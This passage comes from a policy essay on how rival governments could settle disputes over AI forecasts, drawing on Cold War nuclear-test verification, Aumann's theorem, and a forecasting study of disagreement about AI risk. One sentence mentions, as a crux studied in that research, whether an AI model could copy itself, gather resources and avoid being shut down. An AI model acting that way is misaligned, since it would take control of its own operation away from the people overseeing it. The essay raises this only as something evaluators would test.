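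| Chip output | Good when built from known supplies of parts; otherwise off by two to four times | Depends on export rules and on new designs |
| Largest training run | Uncertain, because companies can change plans and keep the result secret | The same, with more time for plans to change |
| Weapons a rival will choose to build | Much better once satellites can count them | Wrong by a factor of two for Backfires and far more for early ICBMs |

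The first column covers a few years of AI forecasts, most of them about American companies. Forecasts of Chinese models could be less accurate, because outsiders know less about Chinese developers' plans. In the arms forecasts, too, governments were guessing at a rival's choices. A government forecasting its own chip purchases knows much more about those choices, so its forecast could be far more accurate if it is honest. Khrushchev could have corrected the American estimate in 1958, but he made a false claim instead.

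A rival could reasonably ask for ranges instead of single numbers, and check whether the ranges are wide enough. If the defense secretaries had meant their ranges to have an 80% chance of containing the truth, with an equal chance of missing on either side, Soviet deployments should have exceeded the high end about 5 times in 51, but they exceeded it 42 times. A government that offered a range for AI today could show how often ranges made by the same method would have contained the results of the past two years. Its rival could repeat that calculation from public data without trusting anyone.

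## How disagreements can be examined

Repeating a rival's calculation shows whether the arithmetic is right, but the formula may still not suit the case. In the 1980s American officials said the Soviet Union had probably broken the 1974 treaty limit of 150 kilotons on underground nuclear tests. The argument was over how to convert the strength of the seismic waves recorded by American instruments into kilotons, and few people doubted the measurements themselves.

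### A formula from the wrong test site

Seismologists measure explosions on a logarithmic scale, where each whole step of magnitude means a wave ten times as large. To convert magnitude into yield $Y$, in kilotons, they fit a line to explosions whose yields they already know. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give these lines for hard rock at Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, and in Nevada:

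$$m_{\text{Semipalatinsk}} = 4.45 + 0.75\log_{10}Y, \qquad m_{\text{Nevada}} = 3.92 + 0.81\log_{10}Y$$

A 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk should therefore have a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who put that number into Nevada's formula would get

$$\log_{10}Y = \frac{6.08-3.92}{0.81} \approx 2.67$$

or about 470 kilotons. A legal test would look more than three times too large.

The rock under Nevada absorbs more of the P-waves' energy because the upper mantle there is hot. Seismologists call the resulting difference in magnitude the bias between the two sites.

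Evidence of the bias appeared long before the treaty. In 1960 a Soviet delegation reported that 660 tons of chemical explosive had produced the same seismic signal as a 5-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada. The American expert Albert Latter refused to believe it because the Soviets had given no confirming details. Khalturin and colleagues say the bias now makes the Soviet report understandable. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, where the mantle weakens seismic waves less than in Nevada, as it does at Semipalatinsk. The formula used for Nevada gave a yield of 300 kilotons, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993).

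The US government adopted a correction in 1977, but it was too small. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, put the official correction at 0.2 magnitude units and their own estimate for Semipalatinsk at 0.45. With the two formulas above, a true yield of 150 kilotons would produce these readings:

| Correction subtracted from the magnitude | Yield that Nevada's formula gives |
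|---|---|
| None | 467 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 264 kilotons |
| 0.4 | 150 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 130 kilotons |

According to van der Vink and Paine, the Air Force's scientific panel chose about half the correction the data suggested, so that it would be unlikely to underestimate Soviet tests. This caution made legal tests look like violations, and from 1981 to 1990 successive administrations reported "likely" Soviet breaches. The government also kept the constants in its formula secret, so Moscow could not repeat the calculation and point to the error.

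Officials added to the confusion by treating a bias as random error. In the 1970s they thought their estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Combining three independent methods with that accuracy would cut the random error to a factor of about 1.5. But if all three relied on waves that Nevada's mantle weakens, averaging them would not reduce the bias.

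Critics of the treaty were suspicious of the correction. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argues that the Carter administration introduced it to avoid confronting Moscow, and that within a year the Soviets were again testing at about twice the limit. The magnitudes of the largest Soviet tests did rise, from 5.8 just after the limit took effect in 1976 to 6.2 a few years later. Under Evernden and Marsh's version of the Nevada formula, a magnitude of 6.2 corresponds to a yield of about 630 kilotons with no correction, 355 with the official correction and 173 with theirs.

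A correction that reclassifies apparent violations as legal tests should be checked independently. Evernden and Marsh estimated the yields of 33 Soviet tests from surface waves, which the hot mantle hardly affects. The uncorrected P-wave formula gave yields three to four times as high, but a correction of 0.45 made the two methods agree at Semipalatinsk.

Even then, the five largest tests came out at about 175 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh suggested that the type of rock or small errors in the formula might explain the excess, though a suspicious reader could call this special pleading. They also cited the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which found no evidence of Soviet cheating. Its finding is more convincing because the laboratory designed and tested nuclear weapons and had little to gain from clearing the Soviet Union.

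### The Joint Verification Experiment

The calibration explosions of 1988 followed an agreement in December 1987. The two governments held the first on 17 August in Nevada and the second on 14 September at Semipalatinsk. Both explosions had to be between 100 and 150 kilotons, and each side brought its own instruments. The American test cost $25 million and was held only to demonstrate the measuring methods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*.

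The United States favoured a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. They use the rate at which the cable shortens to work out the speed of the shock wave, and a formula converts that speed into a yield. The method needs careful preparation, because an error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable can change the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The White House called CORRTEX the most accurate technique available, and said the experiment should give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept routine use of the method (Reagan Library, 1988).

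The governments also exchanged the yields of five earlier tests at each site, but kept the official results secret. Newspapers reported some of them:

| Explosion | American measurement | Soviet measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada, August | 155–163 kilotons (CORRTEX) | 140 kilotons (distant seismic stations) |
| Semipalatinsk, September | 115 kilotons (on site) | 122 kilotons (on site) |

If those figures are right, the method the US government trusted most made an American test look like a violation. The State Department said the test had respected the limit. That was plausible, because a method with a 30% margin of error could measure a 125-kiloton explosion as 160 kilotons. The government had been much less willing to allow for such errors when measuring Soviet tests.

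The September result was more useful for the old dispute because two rival teams had measured a Soviet explosion on site and differed by only 6%. An explosion of 118 kilotons should have a magnitude of about 6.0 under the formula for Semipalatinsk. For that magnitude, Nevada's formula gives 375 kilotons, or 213 with the official correction. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, reports that the on-site yields agreed with formulas that already included the full correction for bias.

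The yield of one explosion could not establish the yields of the others. Sykes found that P-waves behave differently even in different parts of the same Soviet test area, so seismologists need a slightly different formula for each part to estimate yields most accurately. He combined two types of wave to estimate the yields of 66 explosions there. The largest, at 193 kilotons, took place in 1973, before the 150-kiloton limit applied. If he was right, the Soviet Union might still have exceeded the limit occasionally, but not by a factor of two. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020) reported that a revised formula closely fits the yields Russia announced in the early 1990s.

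The experiment's value to diplomats is clearer than its value to historians. In 1990 the Bush administration stopped calling Soviet violations "likely" and said only that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the limit. That September the Senate approved the treaty, with new arrangements for measuring tests. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the experiment with making this possible. It quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada and valued meeting American nuclear physicists more than the measuring techniques.

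Van der Vink and Paine write that some American officials welcomed the argument over accuracy because it delayed a complete test ban. CORRTEX suited these officials because it cannot detect a secret test, since it works only when the host announces an explosion and lets its rival drill a hole beside it. In 1987 the White House also rejected a plan for 12 American seismic stations in the Soviet Union while complaining that seismologists lacked Soviet data.

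Both men supported a test ban, and van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress that the administration attacked. But the contradiction over the stations supports their account. The study warned that technical evidence alone cannot show that a treaty is verifiable, because people must also judge how much risk of cheating to accept.

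A similar mistake could occur with AI, although this is an inference. Suppose American analysts estimate how much compute a Chinese model used by comparing its test scores with those of American models. If the Chinese developer's methods are three times as efficient, the analysts will overestimate its compute threefold and may accuse Beijing of hiding chips. To settle the dispute, the two countries would have to compare training methods, not just recount the declared chips. They could perhaps each train small models on the same machines with the same data.

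### Disputes over data and disputes over models

Two governments can disagree about a forecast because they believe different facts or because they draw different conclusions from the same facts. Let $Q$ be a question they can answer soon, such as whether China's chip output will double next year. As in the earlier example of export rules, each government's forecast of a later outcome is an average of what it expects if the answer to $Q$ is yes and what it expects if the answer is no, weighted by how likely it thinks each answer is.

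In a pure data dispute, both governments agree that the outcome has an 80% chance if $Q$ is true and a 20% chance if it isn't. Washington thinks $Q$ is 90% likely, and Beijing thinks it is 10% likely. Their forecasts are

$$0.9 \times 80\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 74\%, \qquad 0.1 \times 80\% + 0.9 \times 20\% = 26\%$$

Once they learn whether $Q$ is true, both will say 80% or both will say 20%, and the gap of 48 points disappears.

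In a model dispute, Washington and Beijing might agree that $Q$ has a 50% chance of being true but disagree about what it would mean for the outcome. Washington gives the outcome a 90% chance if $Q$ is true and 60% if it is false, while Beijing gives it 40% and 10%, so their forecasts are 75% and 25%. If $Q$ proves true, the forecasts move to 90% and 40%, and if it proves false, to 60% and 10%. Either way, both governments have learned something important but remain 50 points apart.

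A crux is a question whose answer would bring two disagreeing forecasters closer together. $Q$ is a perfect crux in the first case. In the second, its answer moves each forecast by 15 points but brings them no closer together, so it isn't a crux. Governments that only ask which news would change their minds could therefore spend a lot of effort on a question that doesn't reduce their disagreement.

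The dispute in Vienna over Warsaw Pact troop numbers was mostly about data, but nobody could collect the data that would have ended it. The dispute over Soviet nuclear tests was about a model, and scientists could make progress because so much of it depended on one number, the bias between two test sites. A disagreement about whether AI can replace human researchers may be harder to resolve, because it may depend on several assumptions that nobody can measure separately.

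### What Aumann's theorem requires

A famous result in game theory seems to rule out lasting disagreement. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Robert Aumann proved that if two people start with the same probabilities, learn different things, and update correctly, their new probabilities for an event must be equal if those probabilities are common knowledge. This holds even if neither person reveals their evidence.

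For example, two analysts start with a 50% chance that AI progress will be fast. Each then reads a different secret report that is right 80% of the time. One report predicts fast progress and moves its reader to 80%, and the other predicts slow progress and moves its reader to 20%. When the analysts announce these numbers, each can work out what the other's report predicted. The two reports cancel out, so both analysts return to 50%. In more complicated cases, reaching agreement may take several rounds of announcements, as John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982).

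Exchanging honest forecasts could let rival governments pool what their intelligence services know without showing each other any documents. But they would still disagree if they started from different views. Suppose one analyst starts at 80% and another at 20%, and their separate reports move them to about 94% and 6%. Exchanging honest numbers would bring them back only to 80% and 20%, so they would still be 60 points apart after pooling all their evidence.

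The theorem also requires common knowledge, which rivals lack. If Washington suspects that Beijing's 20% is a bluff, it can't use that number to work out what Beijing's secret report said, and Beijing has the same problem with Washington's 80%. A government also isn't a single reasoner, as the American armed services' competing estimates during the missile gap showed. The theorem is more useful as a checklist. If two governments still disagree after comparing forecasts, at least one of its assumptions must have failed, and they can go through the assumptions to look for the cause.

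### Eight weeks of arguing about AI risk

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) tested how much honest opponents could settle through adversarial collaboration, in which they design a study together and agree on what evidence would count. Team B, by contrast, had one side of a dispute write its own estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 AI experts who were worried about the technology and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. For eight weeks in the spring of 2023, they read each other's arguments, debated them and looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers could change their minds.

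By the end, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. Neither group had moved substantially towards the other. One of the best cruxes was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI model could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer could be expected to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap by only about one point.

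The institute found little sign that the participants had misunderstood each other or expected very different things to happen by 2030. They disagreed more about what would happen after that, and about how much weight to give theoretical arguments versus historical trends. These are mostly differences between the participants' models, so it makes sense that no short-term question could close much of the gap.

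The two groups came much closer when the institute instead asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or wellbeing as well as extinction. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the worried group 40%. Many of the sceptics apparently thought AI could do great harm, but not so soon or so completely. Two governments that start by debating a single headline probability could miss a similar area of agreement.

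The experiment's 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, so they cannot represent everyone in the debate, let alone two governments. If anything, their task was easier than diplomats' would be, because they had no armies or export controls to protect and had agreed to spend weeks listening to their opponents.

For its later *Conditional Trees* (2024), the institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find better questions. They produced 75 questions about events that would change their views on AI risk. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their own forecasts. The average new question due to resolve by 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Careful interviews therefore seem to help people find informative questions, but the answers can still leave two rivals as far apart as before.

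### The dispute over automated AI research

Experts are also divided over what will happen as AI does more of the research that improves AI. Some expect each improvement to speed up the next until AI far exceeds human abilities, while others expect progress to hit a bottleneck. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) describe a workshop on the subject that Georgetown University's CSET held in July 2025. They warn that new data may not resolve the dispute, because each camp's assumptions let it explain away contrary evidence.

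If AI models improve rapidly at programming, an optimist who expects explosive AI progress will see this as a step towards automating everything else. A sceptic can reply that programming tasks are unusually easy to describe and check, so models will only reach the next obstacle sooner. If models keep failing at a seemingly simple task such as using a mouse and keyboard, the sceptic will see a basic weakness and the optimist will blame poor software.

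Toner and colleagues describe several patterns that could all look alike at first. In one, AI automates more and more research, and the gains compound. In another, automation spreads but research yields too little to keep progress accelerating. A third takes its name from Amdahl's law, a rule in computing about how the slowest part of a job limits the whole. If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast and people still do the rest at the old speed, research as a whole speeds up only

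$$\frac{1}{0.2 + 0.8/10} \approx 3.6$$

times. Even infinitely fast AI could raise that only to five. In a fourth pattern, researchers keep discovering new kinds of work that only people can do.

An example with numbers shows why data alone may not be enough. Economists measure the returns to research with a number $r$. If doubling research effort eventually makes AI software $2^r$ times as efficient, then progress can feed on itself when AI does the research and $r$ is above 1. If software efficiency grows $a$-fold a year while compute for experiments grows $k$-fold and research staff $l$-fold, and compute counts for two-thirds of research effort, a rough estimate is

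$$r = \frac{\ln a}{\frac{2}{3}\ln k + \frac{1}{3}\ln l}$$

At OpenAI between 2022 and 2025, compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. Estimates of efficiency gains range from about threefold a year to the tenfold that IFP suggests. The result also depends on whether a huge number of AI researchers could keep making progress without more chips. If chips still limited them, only the share of effort that comes from labour would grow, which cuts the effective value of $r$ to a third:

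| Software efficiency gains | If AI researchers can manage without more chips | If chips still limit research |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Tenfold a year | 2.0 | 0.67 |

For two governments that both accept the left-hand column, the rate of efficiency gains is a crux, because it determines whether $r$ is above 1. But if one government accepts the left-hand column and the other accepts the right-hand column, proof of tenfold gains would widen their disagreement, because one would expect an explosion and the other still wouldn't. Better estimates of growth would not remove this problem, though these ones are crude, partly because they ignore research from outside OpenAI that the company used.

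An experiment could test the assumption that separates the columns by randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and having them try to improve the same AI system. If compute counts for two-thirds of research effort, a team with a tenth of the chips would have its effective effort cut by a factor of $10^{2/3}$, or about 4.6. If good ideas matter much more than chips, the cut would be far smaller. Other experiments could train old algorithms on new data and new algorithms on old data to measure how much of the progress comes from each. They could also check whether methods discovered in small training runs work in large ones.

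Experiments like these would narrow the dispute without ending it. A few dozen people with small budgets may not behave like a million AI researchers, some of whom would have to wait for each other's results. Testing a method at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model, and few organisations have that much. The argument over what sped up progress at Anthropic is already an example of the problem Toner and colleagues describe.

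Toner and colleagues still want companies to collect more data, and some of their indicators could help distinguish the patterns. If human researchers kept moving to new kinds of work as AI took over the old ones, that would support the fourth pattern. If companies gave a growing share of their compute to experiments designed by AI, that would suggest their leaders trusted AI with more than routine programming. A rival would need to see such figures over several years, but companies treat most as trade secrets.

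### Where governments have taken their doubts

The United States and the Soviet Union had a permanent body for raising such disagreements. In December 1972 they set up the Standing Consultative Commission to deal with questions about their first strategic arms agreements. Its delegations met privately in Geneva at least twice a year, so either government could ask an awkward question without publicly accusing the other.

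The commission helped settle a dispute over missile silos. In 1973 American intelligence spotted new silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile bases, which would break the agreed freeze on new launchers if they were for missiles. Soviet delegates told the commission that the silos were underground control posts for launching missiles housed elsewhere. American analysts kept watching, and by early 1977 Washington had accepted the explanation. The process took more than three years, but it worked because the Soviet explanation implied a prediction about the sites that satellites could check.

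The commission failed to resolve a dispute over a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new missile early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites found the Krasnoyarsk radar, which was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Siberia. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. Both governments knew where the radar was and which way it faced, so they argued about its purpose. The delegates could not settle that while Moscow had a reason to hide the answer. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty.

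The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has stricter deadlines. A member that suspects a secret test can ask the suspected country for an explanation, and that country must reply within 48 hours. The member that raised the suspicion can also send its question through the treaty's executive council or request an inspection, which at least 30 of the council's 51 members must approve. Governments have never used this procedure because the treaty has not entered into force.

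Open data has already helped resolve a disagreement of this kind. In August 1997 some American officials suspected a Russian nuclear test on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists used recordings from several countries to place the event under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the test site. Anyone who doubted them could examine the same recordings. By November the CIA had accepted that the event wasn't a nuclear test.

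The United States and China could create a similar commission for forecasts through their AI dialogue. A 48-hour deadline would suit a question about data, such as whether a declared total includes rented chips. Specialists would need weeks to work through a dispute over a model, and a dispute over intentions might stay open for years, as the one over the Krasnoyarsk radar did.

### An order of steps for an AI dispute

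No governments have publicly tried to settle an AI forecast dispute in this way, so the following procedure is inferred from the cases above. The two sides would first agree on the exact question, because they may be forecasting different things. They would then swap inputs, rerun each other's calculations and look for the points on which their disagreement depends. After that, they would design a joint test and finally publish both views.

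The joint AI model described earlier can show why the order matters. Suppose both governments use it to forecast when China's effective compute will have grown a thousandfold, assuming the same tenfold yearly efficiency gains as before. Washington expects China's compute to grow 1.5-fold a year under tight export rules, but thinks AI is about to double the speed of research. Beijing expects compute to grow 2.8-fold a year and the speed of research to stay the same. Washington's forecast is 17 months and Beijing's is 25, a gap of eight months.

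If the two governments settled the chip dispute in Beijing's favour, Washington's forecast would fall to 15 months and the gap would grow to ten. If they settled it in Washington's favour, Beijing's forecast would rise to 31 months and the gap would grow to 14. The gap would grow in both cases because their disagreements about chips and research partly offset each other. If they instead agreed on the speed of research, the gap would shrink to two months or six, depending on whose estimate they used. A government that did this exercise first would know to examine the speed of research before sending inspectors to count chips.

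The disagreement therefore depends mainly on the speed of research, and the governments could look for a way to test it together. They might give the same openly available AI model to a randomly chosen half of a group of American and Chinese researchers, then compare how quickly the two halves complete the same projects. Before the test, each government should write down how each possible result would change its forecast. If neither would change its forecast much, or both would move it by the same amount in the same direction, they should design a different test.

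Such a test would measure the effect of today's AI, but the forecast depends on the AI of the next two years, so the governments could still reasonably disagree afterwards. They should then publish both forecasts, along with the inputs they share, the assumption they still disagree on, and the result that each government said would change its mind. If Washington had done this in 1977, it would have had to publish the 0.2 correction, and seismologists in both countries could have compared it with the 1965 Alaskan test.
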